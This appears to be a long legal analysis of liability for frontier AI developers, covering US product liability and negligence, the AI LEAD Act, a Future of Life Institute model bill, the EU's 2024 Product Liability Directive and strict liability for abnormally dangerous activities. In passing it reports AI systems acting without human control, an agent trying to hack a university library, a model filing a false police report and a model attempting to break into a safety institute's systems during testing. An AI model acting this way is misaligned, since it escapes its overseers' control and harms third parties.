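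Courts could extend the rule to free releases, but that would also make the wrong people liable, because everyone in the chain of distribution is liable for a defective product. A hobbyist who built a free model into a free app could then be liable for the model's defects along with the company that trained it.

He also worries that jurors will judge the finished product when they should judge the company's conduct. Suppose a developer's software flags suspicious use, the staff who should review the flags ignore them, and a user then commits a crime with the model's help. The model may not be defective. The victim could add a negligence claim, but courts dislike verdicts that find a company negligent but its product not defective. In 1998 a California court held that General Motors could not have been negligent in designing its Blazer if the design was not defective.

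Bystanders fare badly for a related reason. Product liability grew out of efforts to protect consumers, and although injured bystanders can now sue, consumers' expectations still shape the tests. In another 1998 case, a federal appeals court rejected claims against the maker of fertiliser that a bomber had turned into a weapon, because the claimants could not show that it was less safe than a farmer would expect. A frontier developer faces similar conflicts. Training an open-weight model so that nobody can use it to start a pandemic would make it less useful to biologists, who are its customers, while the people it protects may never have heard of it. (The European test refers to the safety that "a person" is entitled to expect, which is kinder to bystanders.)

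American courts may soon have to address AI developers' liability in cases about ChatGPT. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), a federal suit concerns Soelberg's suicide and a separate state suit concerns the killing of his mother. A woman is also suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her claim, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

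The objection about sales is the strongest of these, because better jury instructions cannot fix it. The others concern the questions judges put to juries, and legislatures can change those questions.

### The AI LEAD Act

Some scholars would leave these questions to the courts. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general tort principles already cover new technologies, and that technology-specific statutes go out of date and protect large incumbents. That is a fair warning about detailed rules, but leaving the matter to judges has produced contradictory rulings on whether software is a product, sometimes within one state. A short statute could settle the question.

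The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Democrat Richard Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would settle nationally whether AI systems are products for liability purposes. One supporter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* points out that product liability already covers everything from car brakes to aspirin.

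The bill creates a federal right to sue. It covers almost any AI system, with no threshold of computing power. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system, for their own or others' use. Harm includes death, physical injury, property damage, financial and reputational injury, and emotional distress. Covering purely financial loss would by itself be a large change from ordinary tort law.

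A claimant can win by showing that the developer took too little care over the design or warnings, that the system did not match an express promise, or that the developer sold or distributed the system in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse. On the last ground, the developer is liable even if it exercised all possible care.

To win a design claim, a plaintiff must normally prove a reasonable alternative design, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill defines design broadly, to include the selection of training data, testing, auditing and the system's unexpected behaviours. This largely answers Ramakrishnan's point about hidden tendencies. A court may also infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, which is similar to the malfunction inference he proposes for negligence. A system that violates an applicable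 safety statute is automatically defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses, while compliance is only evidence in the developer's favour. Developers need not warn of obvious risks, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18.

It is unclear how strict this liability would be. The bill attaches the alternative-design requirement to the claim based on reasonable care, and does not define a defective condition for the strict claim. Claimants would plead the strict claim and argue that they need not prove an alternative design. A judge would probably apply the existing tests for a defect, and in most design cases the claimant would then have to prove something like negligence.

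A deployer, such as a hospital that licenses a model, is not liable merely for using the model as the developer intended. It becomes liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the model or intentionally misuses it and so causes harm. Otherwise, once a solvent developer is before the court, the judge must dismiss the hospital from the case at the hospital's request. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the hospital can be held liable in its place, with a right to recover the money from the developer later. Developers may not use contracts to waive or unreasonably limit their liability.

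The bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, including suits over earlier harm, and would leave states free to adopt stronger protections. Its prospects are poor. WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* lists no action since the bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still had it at that stage in late August 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Senators are still interested in the subject, however. Around the end of September 2026, members of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

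### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

States could act without Congress. Tsalidis, in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, offers them a template, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published in July 2026. (The institute has a separate bill for strict liability.)

This bill covers a much narrower group, frontier developers. These are companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, or that develop or control a frontier model. The bill defines a frontier model as one that can handle at least two domains of human cognitive activity and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption to infrastructure if it operated without meaningful human control. A smaller model could therefore qualify if it were dangerous enough. The definition of a developer also includes affiliates that manage model development,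 but excludes passive investors.

The bill makes a frontier model a product for all purposes of the state's product liability law, even if the developer delivers it as a service. It also treats harmful outputs as the product of the model, which would eliminate Judge Conway's distinction between an app and the expressions within it. The developer counts as the manufacturer unless it proves that someone else substantially altered the model in a way that caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning does not count as an alteration, and neither does any modification that the developer should have known the model's release would enable.

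The state's existing tests for a defect would remain, but courts would also have to consider whether a person could realistically have understood and stopped what the model was doing, so an off switch that nobody could use in time would not be enough. Courts would look at the developer's security, safeguards and monitoring after release, and at whether its testing was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. Matching industry practice would not by itself excuse a developer that fell short in these areas. The developer would have to keep its test results and logs for at least six years, and if it could not produce them, the court could infer that they were unfavourable to it.

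These provisions answer Sharkey's critics by including the developer's procedures in the definition of a defect. They also make the supposedly strict rule look even more like negligence, since courts must repeatedly decide what was reasonable. Claimants mainly gain certainty that the model is a product, and much better access to evidence.

Deployers fare worse under this bill than under the Senate bill. Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm are jointly and severally liable, which ordinarily means that the victim can collect full damages from any one of them. Suppose a patient suffers $10 million of harm, and a court holds the developer 90% responsible and the hospital 10%. The patient could collect the full $10 million from the hospital, which would then have to pursue the developer for $9 million. However, the bill voids any contract that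 requires the hospital to cover the developer's liability.

*New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes Assembly Bill A5607, which would treat chatbots as consumer products. Providers would have a duty to ensure that using a chatbot does not injure a user, and reasonable care would be no defence. This could be stricter than ordinary product liability, but the duty concerns injuries to users, so a bystander might have no claim under it. The bill has been before the Assembly Appropriations Committee since 19 October 2026.

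### The three cases under product liability

Hugging Face's claim would fail under the ordinary rules, because OpenAI never sold or distributed the research model mainly responsible for the attack and product liability does not normally cover purely economic loss. Each of the two bills would remove one of these obstacles. The AI LEAD Act covers financial injury and treats a company that builds AI for its own commercial use as a developer, but its design provisions refer to the time of "sale or distribution". Hugging Face would have to argue that the clause on reasonable care does not depend on a sale. The institute's bill imposes liability on everyone in a defective model's "value chain", including people who only train it, so it arguably does not require a sale. But it does not define harm, and a state court would probably keep the usual limits on recovery for economic loss.

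The Raine family has a much better claim if ChatGPT is a product. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, the family argues that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Few parents would expect a homework aid to discuss suicide methods with their son, if that is what happened. Under California's risk-utility test, the family would have to show that the design was a substantial factor in Adam's death, and OpenAI would then have to justify the design. OpenAI's argument that Adam broke the terms of use would be weaker than it might seem, because makers must allow for foreseeable misuse. If the judge follows *Garcia*, the family should concentrate on missing safeguards and on a design meant to please users, more than on particular replies. If the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service, the family still has its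 negligence claim.

The victims of the open-weight attack would first need to show that publishing the weights was a commercial distribution. The consumer-expectations test would help them little, because the model performed as the criminal expected. Under the risk-utility test, they might argue that the developer should have made the safeguards harder to remove through further training, or left the most dangerous material out of the training data. The developer would answer that legitimate researchers needed the abilities these changes would restrict. If the victims' complaint is that the developer should not have published the weights at all, they are not proposing an alternative design, and courts rarely find a useful product defective without one.

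The institute's bill would help plaintiffs a good deal. The developer could not blame the criminal's changes to the model if it should have known that publishing the weights would make them possible, and the court would have to consider whether the developer had tested how easily people could remove the safeguards. The Senate bill also excuses a developer only for modifications that it did not authorise or reasonably anticipate, and frontier developers know that people strip safeguards from open models. Neither bill specifies what a court should do if the criminal could have used another company's model.

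## The European Union's new product liability rules

American judges are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product, but the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes software a product throughout the EU. The directive replaces a 1985 product liability law and covers products first supplied or put into use in the EU after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026.) Earlier products stay under the old rules.

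A directive binds companies only through national law. This one requires each of the 27 member states to change its law by 9 December 2026. On most points the states may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive.

### What counts as a product and as a defect

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists AI systems among the software covered and treats their developers as manufacturers. This applies whether the software runs on the customer's machine or is accessed over the internet, so OpenAI could not avoid the rules by calling ChatGPT a service.

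Information, such as the content of an e-book, is still not a product, and a developer could argue that a chatbot's replies are information too. The courts have yet to consider this argument, but it will probably fail. A chatbot behaves mainly by replying, and under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

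A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The relevant expectations are those of the public at large, so bystanders count as much as customers. The court considers the product's design, instructions and foreseeable use, including predictable misuse by children. An unsafe product is still defective even if its warning lists every conceivable danger.

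Unlike in many American states, the claimant doesn't have to propose a reasonable alternative design. But the directive gives judges no method for deciding how safe a chatbot ought to be, and some may weigh risks against benefits, as American juries do.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, and whether the manufacturer still controls the product. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. It can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release, but this defence fails if the cause was the manufacturer's own update or the lack of an update needed for safety. For example, if a developer changes its chatbot in March so that it flatters users more, and this harms a user in April, the developer cannot escape liability by showing that the chatbot behaved well at its launch a year earlier.

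### Who pays, and for which losses

The manufacturer is liable, and so is a company that puts its own name on someone else's product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as most frontier developers are, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If a defective model makes a hospital's diagnostic app defective, an injured patient can sue both the app's maker and the model's developer, each for the whole loss. Contracts cannot limit the patient's rights, and member states cannot cap the damages.

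Victims can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. They will no longer bear the first €500 of property damage themselves (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Only human beings can claim. The directive excludes property used exclusively for business, data used even partly for business, and pure economic loss. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will therefore be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). National law may still allow other claims for the excluded losses, usually on proof of fault.

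Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Supply can be commercial even when the software is free, as when a company gives it away to promote its business or in exchange for users' personal data. If a company builds a volunteer's free software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the software's defects. A hobbyist who releases a free app would normally be exempt, which avoids one of Ramakrishnan's worries about extending product liability to free releases.

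### Court-ordered disclosure

Many European courts have traditionally given claimants little access to the other side's documents. Under the new rules, a claimant must present enough facts and evidence, perhaps a chat transcript and some medical records, to make her claim plausible, which is much easier than proving it. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal.

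A disclosure order has to be necessary and proportionate, so the claimant cannot search the company's files at large. The judge can protect trade secrets by allowing redactions or limiting who attends a hearing, and can make the developer present technical evidence in an understandable form. According to the preamble, disclosure extends to documents that the defendant must create by compiling evidence it already holds. A court could ask for a table of how often a developer's monitoring flagged conversations about self-harm, even if no such table existed. An August 2026 update to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's bill expressly allows such orders, while Finland's would confine judges to how existing evidence is presented.

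If the developer fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. But a developer that never ran a test has no result to disclose, so the claimant needs one of the other presumptions.

### The presumptions of defect and causation

The claimant starts with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the link between them. National law often demands a high degree of probability, which can be more than the American "more likely than not". The directive lightens this burden in five situations:

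| What the court finds | What it must presume |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect | Causation |
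| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these. The second may be of limited use at first, because the EU has delayed a core part of its AI Act, including some of the safety rules a developer could break.

The last presumption could matter most for AI. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. She must still show that a defect or causal link is "likely", a word the directive does not define. "Likely" presumably means less than the usual standard of proof, since the presumption would otherwise be pointless. The bills in Finland and Sweden use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*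 (2026), and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

The developer that spent $1 million on care instead of $3 million escaped liability for negligence because the odds on causation were exactly even. Under these rules, if a European court found that the missing safeguards made the model defective and that the harm was typical of such a defect, the developer would have to disprove causation. It could not do that on even odds, so it would have to pay.

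### The Raine case in a European court

If a sixteen-year-old in Germany died in 2027 after conversations like Adam Raine's, OpenAI might argue that the old law applies, because ChatGPT was on the market long before December 2026. The parents would reply that a new model is a substantial modification. Under the preamble, a substantially modified product counts as supplied on the date of the change.

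Transcripts in which the chatbot discussed suicide methods with a child would probably make the claim plausible. The parents could then ask for OpenAI's safety tests, its records of what its monitoring flagged in their son's conversations, and internal messages about the launch date, which would bear on the Raines' allegation that OpenAI rushed its evaluation. OpenAI could also ask for evidence, including about the boy's earlier mental health.

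If OpenAI withheld the records, the court would presume a defect. If it handed them over, the parents could try to show an obvious malfunction, but OpenAI could reasonably reply that this case is less obvious than the preamble's example of an exploding glass bottle, because the chatbot discussed methods but also repeatedly urged the user to seek help. The parents would do better to argue directly that the public is entitled to expect more safety from a service that teenagers foreseeably use. OpenAI's terms of use and crisis messages would not by themselves defeat that argument.

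Causation is again the hardest part. A court decides what damage is typical of a defect mainly by looking at similar cases, and the comparable American suits have produced settlements rather than verdicts. The parents could instead argue that causation is too difficult to prove. But much of their difficulty would lie in knowing what their son would otherwise have done, and a court might not regard that as the technical or scientific complexity the directive mainly has in mind. They would also have to show that the chatbot was a likely cause. If the court did presume causation, OpenAI would have to show that the boy's death had other causes, and the uncertainty that weakens the Raines' case in California would make that harder.

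OpenAI could ask the court to reduce the award because the boy broke its terms of use, though a judge may be reluctant to blame a child for foreseeable behaviour. The German parents would have a better chance of winning than the Raines, but might receive less. The directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages, and leaves payment for grief to national law.

### The other two cases

Hugging Face has no claim under the directive, because it is a company. OpenAI's decision not to sell the research model would matter less in the EU than it does in America. The directive defines a manufacturer to include someone who develops a product for their own use, and the directive also covers the first commercial use in the EU of a product never placed on the market. An internal deployment in Europe might therefore be covered, although a test run entirely in the United States would not. If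 agents in such a European deployment had destroyed someone's private photographs, that person might have had a claim.

In the open-weight case, the developer would first argue that it published free software outside any commercial activity. A frontier developer that sells other AI services would struggle to show this. The developer would then argue that the criminal created the defect by removing the safeguards. The victims could answer that the model was already defective on the day of publication, because its safeguards were so easy to remove. They would have to persuade the court that the public is entitled to expect an open model to resist such changes. If they succeeded, the directive would not allow the developer's liability to be reduced because of the criminal's actions.

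The rules would also exclude many losses. If businesses suffered four-fifths of the $5 billion of damage, the assumed claims would shrink from $7 billion to $3 billion. European awards for the deaths might well be lower too.

### Risks that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, and the preamble refers to the most advanced accessible knowledge, not to what the manufacturer itself knew.

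Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one of every 10,000 conversations with distressed users, and researchers have published a reliable way to simulate such conversations. A developer that simulates *n* of them will see at least one dangerous reply with probability

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

The chance of finding the problem is about 10% with 1,000 simulations and over 99% with 50,000. A developer that ran 1,000, found nothing and honestly believed the chatbot safe cannot use the defence, because existing methods would almost certainly have revealed the problem. The same applies to a developer that ran none. Under negligence, either might argue that 50,000 simulations would have cost too much, but the directive makes no exception for expensive tests.

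A developer therefore cannot gain this defence by failing to look for flaws. The standard does less to encourage the invention of better tests, because it still excuses a flaw that no accessible method can find. The defence refers to knowledge at release "or" during the period of the manufacturer's control, so a developer that still runs an old model probably has to keep up with new research, though it might argue that only knowledge at release counts.

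States may keep existing laws that deny the defence if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also abolish it for particular categories of product if this is proportionate and serves a public interest, but they must notify the Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion. A state could conceivably abolish the defence for frontier models. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

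### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. The Commission wanted it to strengthen claimants' procedural protection (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). Parliament suspended work on it until the AI Act was finished. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "No foreseeable agreement" (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*).

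Shortly before the withdrawal, US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but the proposal was already in trouble, according to Verfassungsblog. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents national governments. Axel Voss, the conservative member who led Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee nevertheless voted in December 2025 against challenging the withdrawal in court.

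Reviving the proposal would not create strict liability. A study that Parliament published in July 2025 goes further and recommends a dedicated strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems (Inside Privacy, *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*). In an October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger and wants the act to cover testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

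Kokalari's reply does not address the fact that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating anyone, a point made by Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the Act. Van Sparrentak's comparison is a little out of date, because the new directive gives the victim of a defective chatbot much the same claim as the victim of a defective charger. Her case is stronger on testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that lawmakers are concerned that European businesses lack full protection when large developers' experiments cause harm. The new directive does not close that gap for Hugging Face.

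### Which states have changed their laws

At least four member states had passed the necessary legislation by early December 2026. Reed Smith reports that Hungary did so in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the German press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and the new rules apply there from 9 December.

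In late summer, the Netherlands and Slovakia had bills before parliament and aimed to adopt them in the autumn. Nine other states, not counting Germany, had drafts, including Italy, Poland and Sweden. France and Ireland had taken only first steps, and Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg and Malta had made no publicly known progress. Januschewsky reports that Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but that its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. If a state misses the deadline, a claimant suing a developer there will generally have to rely on the old national law, under which it may be unclear whether software is a product.

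## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Under the rules described so far, a claimant has to prove that the developer was negligent or that its product was defective. American courts drop that requirement for a short list of activities, such as blasting and storing large quantities of explosives. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, describes the justification that judges and scholars have given for nearly a century. They argue that these activities are reasonable, so carrying them out is not negligent, but that they are extraordinarily dangerous and whoever creates the danger should pay for the harm it causes.

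### From a burst reservoir to a two-part test

The doctrine began with *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case about a flooded coal mine in Lancashire. John Rylands, a mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water broke through old shafts beneath it into Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but the courts held him liable. Justice Blackburn reasoned in 1866 that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes keeps it there at his own risk. The House of Lords upheld the result in 1868, though Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. Some American courts at first rejected the rule as a threat to industry, but most states now apply some version of it.

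The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises the common law in Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1977, lists six factors, which Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies to AI:

1. a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings
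2. the likelihood that the harm will be great
3. the inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care
4. the extent to which the activity is not in common usage
5. the inappropriateness of the activity to the place
6. the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Judges weigh these factors together, and many states still use the list. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) replaced the list with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's value to the community is no longer a separate factor.

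### When reasonable care is enough

In January 1979 a railway tank car began leaking acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic chemical, in a yard near Chicago. The railroad spent about $981,000 on a state-ordered clean-up. It sued American Cyanamid, which had made and shipped the chemical, arguing that sending it through a big city was abnormally dangerous.

In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner rejected strict liability for shipping acrylonitrile, which had leaked from a railroad tank car. As far as the evidence showed, it leaked because someone had maintained or handled the car carelessly. The chemical had not eaten through the car. Careful people could ship it with little risk, so Posner thought liability for negligence gave them enough reason to take care. He saw a use for strict liability where care cannot prevent accidents but moving, changing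 or reducing the activity can.

Posner also stressed that it is activities, not substances, that are abnormally dangerous. By the same reasoning, a model's ability to break into computers would not settle whether testing or releasing it is abnormally dangerous. Showing that a simple precaution would have prevented the accident strengthens a negligence claim but makes it harder to argue that the activity is dangerous even when done with care.

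### Which harms count

Even when an activity qualifies as abnormally dangerous, strict liability covers only harm that comes from the danger that makes it so. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), noise and vibration from blasting upset the mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their kittens. Washington's supreme court refused to apply strict liability because flying debris and shock waves, not the risk of frightening mink, make blasting abnormally dangerous.

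The Restatement (Third) covers physical harm, which leaves out most financial losses and data theft. It also excludes people who came into contact with the activity to benefit from it, so the doctrine mainly protects strangers to the activity.

A defendant can be strictly liable even when someone else's crime causes the harm. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves had blown up an explosives storage site to hide what they had taken. The Alaska Supreme Court held the companies storing the explosives strictly liable, partly because such a crime was not extraordinary. But Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to impose this kind of liability on people who sell or distribute dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. The Restatement's commentary on guns, for example, attributes the danger to their improper use rather than their sale.

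### Training, testing and releasing a frontier model

Whether frontier AI is in common usage depends largely on how a court describes the activity. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not in common usage, because it takes so much computing power. But the Restatement's commentary treats electric wires and gas mains as common even where a single company runs them, since they reach most buildings. That reasoning seems to cover a chatbot that people across the country use every day, but not tests on an unreleased model.

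Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities will spread. He cites Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match the company's newest hacking abilities within a year and a half. As more developers gain such capabilities, it becomes harder to call the activity uncommon. Strict liability could thus cease to apply to a dangerous capability because it is widespread, even if it is no safer. This is a good reason to doubt the common-usage requirement, which the legal economist Steven Shavell has called a mistake, but courts that follow the Restatement have to apply it.

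Training on its own is a computation in a data centre and does not injure anyone. A court would have to base a finding of abnormal danger on what the finished model might do, or on the chance that someone steals the weights. But developers also train models by having them carry out tasks as agents, and this kind of training carries much the same risks as an internal test.

Internal testing of frontier models fits the doctrine best, because few companies do it and the people at risk are strangers. It is less clear whether the risk remains when developers take reasonable care. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other organisations against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, cites reports that developers were investigating thousands of events in which models acted without human control.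 In one, an agent tried to hack a university's digital library, and in another a model sent the Philadelphia police a false report. If several rivals all have such incidents, it may be that no amount of care prevents them, or that all of the companies were careless. These examples also involve little physical harm.

Once a developer releases a model, misuse becomes the larger worry. Under section 20, strict liability requires a risk that remains even when *all* actors take reasonable care. Someone who uses a model to write a computer worm is not taking reasonable care, so a court could disregard that risk, as courts do with the misuse of guns. A court would find it harder to disregard the risk that the model causes serious harm even when its user is careful. The same reasoning applies to open weights, though the developer also loses the ability to withdraw the model.

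The word "foreseeable" is also hard to apply to AI. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that dynamite is highly dangerous but, unlike AI, does harm within predictable limits. AI's unpredictability helps a claimant show that care cannot remove the risk, but it makes it harder to show that the risk was foreseeable. The best answer is probably to define the risk broadly, because developers can foresee that some agents will break into other people's systems, even if they cannot say which agents or which systems.

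### Three proposals to extend the doctrine

Henson argues that some AI tools already meet the six-factor test. She would also drop two factors, common usage and the suitability of the place, and give more weight to the makers' inability to foresee harm. She would limit strict liability to injuries to people and property, and combine it with insurance modelled on that for nuclear power.

Her worked example is a tool for predicting which patients need extra care, which favoured White patients over Black ones. The example is weak because a hospital could detect the bias by comparing how ill the selected patients are. Posner would have left that sort of risk to negligence. Her comparison with early nuclear power suits frontier models better, because their developers admit that they do not fully understand what the models can do.

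In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) puts advanced AI in the same category as blasting and nuclear waste because some risk to digital infrastructure remains whatever developers do. Developers themselves say that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that any guardrails will be imperfect. Under strict liability, the company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for all of any harm caused by testing or using it. Judges and juries would no longer have to work out from cutting-edge research what reasonable care requires.

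Porcaro calls the OpenAI attack a perfect example, but also says the company tested the model with few safeguards. That is evidence that the company took too little care, but weak evidence of what would happen with enough. Porcaro also mentions a model that tried to break into the UK AI Security Institute's systems during a test at the institute. This is better evidence, because the institute is a government body that specialises in testing models safely. But Porcaro reports only an attempt, which might equally show that good isolation works.

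Porcaro admits that the argument "isn't a slam-dunk", because courts have usually applied the doctrine to injuries and property damage, not to financial loss and stolen data. Courts might extend it to those losses, or state legislatures might act first. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous.

Weil (2024) makes the fullest case for strict liability. *The limits of liability* argues that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties who have no choice in the matter bear most of the risk.

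Strict liability would spare victims from proving that the developer was careless or that more care would have prevented the harm. The developer that escaped a negligence claim after spending $1 million on care would have to pay whenever its model caused the harm. Its expected total cost is $7 million if it spends $1 million on care and $6 million if it spends $3 million, so it chooses to spend $3 million without a court having to decide the right level of care.

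Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, argues that liability can work even while people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A developer that is confident in its model should expect to pay little, and if it is wrong it bears the cost of its own mistake. (Weil would also allow punitive damages for the risk of catastrophes too large to compensate, as proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.)

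### The activity-level argument

The best-known economic argument for strict liability distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury call a careful driver negligent for choosing them. Applied to frontier AI, the argument runs:

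1. The harm that developers cause depends on how carefully they work and also on how many models they train, test and release.
2. Negligence asks whether a developer skipped a reasonable precaution, and not whether it should have gone ahead at all.
3. A careful developer therefore pays nothing for the harm that care cannot prevent, and can ignore that harm when deciding how much to do.
4. Strict liability makes the developer pay for that harm too, so it goes ahead only when its gain exceeds the full cost.
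5. With frontier models this remaining harm is large, because some of their failures are beyond anyone's present ability to predict or prevent.

In the earlier table, reasonable care costs $3 million and leaves $3 million of expected harm. Suppose the developer could release three more models with the same care costs and expected harm, earning $9 million, $5 million and $2 million. Under negligence it releases the first two, because each earns more than the $3 million it spends on care. Under strict liability it also pays for the harm, so each release costs it $6 million and it releases only the first. If nobody else benefits from the second model, releasing it leaves society $1 million worse off, so strict liability gives the better result.

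In general, a developer with gain *b* from a release goes ahead under negligence when *b* > *x*\*, where *x*\* is the cost of reasonable care. Under strict liability it goes ahead when

*b* > *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*H*

The second and fifth premises are the controversial ones. Weil writes in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" against emergent behaviours that science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court can't name a precaution the developer should have taken.

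Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid remarked that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also thinks the comparison with driving is misleading, because people accept that drivers sometimes take the scenic route, but no such custom excuses releasing a model that might steal or kill. A developer that told a jury it could not reduce such a risk would risk punitive damages.

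He is right that the second premise overstates the law, and so does Weil's claim that negligence has no effect. But the precedents deal with extreme cases, such as a drug that nobody should take. In the example above, the case for holding back the $5 million model rests on a margin of $1 million, and no jury would have figures precise enough to detect it. Weil's argument is stronger still for internal testing. Suppose a company runs a dangerous test a thousand times when a hundred would have been enough. Each run adds some risk, but a victim would struggle to persuade a judge that the particular run that hurt her was one too many. Negligence can reach the decision to build or release a model that is plainly too dangerous, but it does much less to limit how many moderately dangerous activities a company carries out.

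### Benefits that the developer cannot capture

Suppose the second model is also worth $4 million to people who never pay the developer, such as programmers who use it to fix security flaws. The total benefit is then $9 million and the total cost is still $6 million, so the developer ought to release it. It will do so under negligence but not under strict liability, where it would pay for all of the harm and collect only part of the benefit.

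Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability has most force when someone misuses a model. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. Making the original developer pay in either case would discourage it from offering something valuable. The developer would also find it hard to insure against misuse of a general-purpose model, because the possible misuses are so varied.

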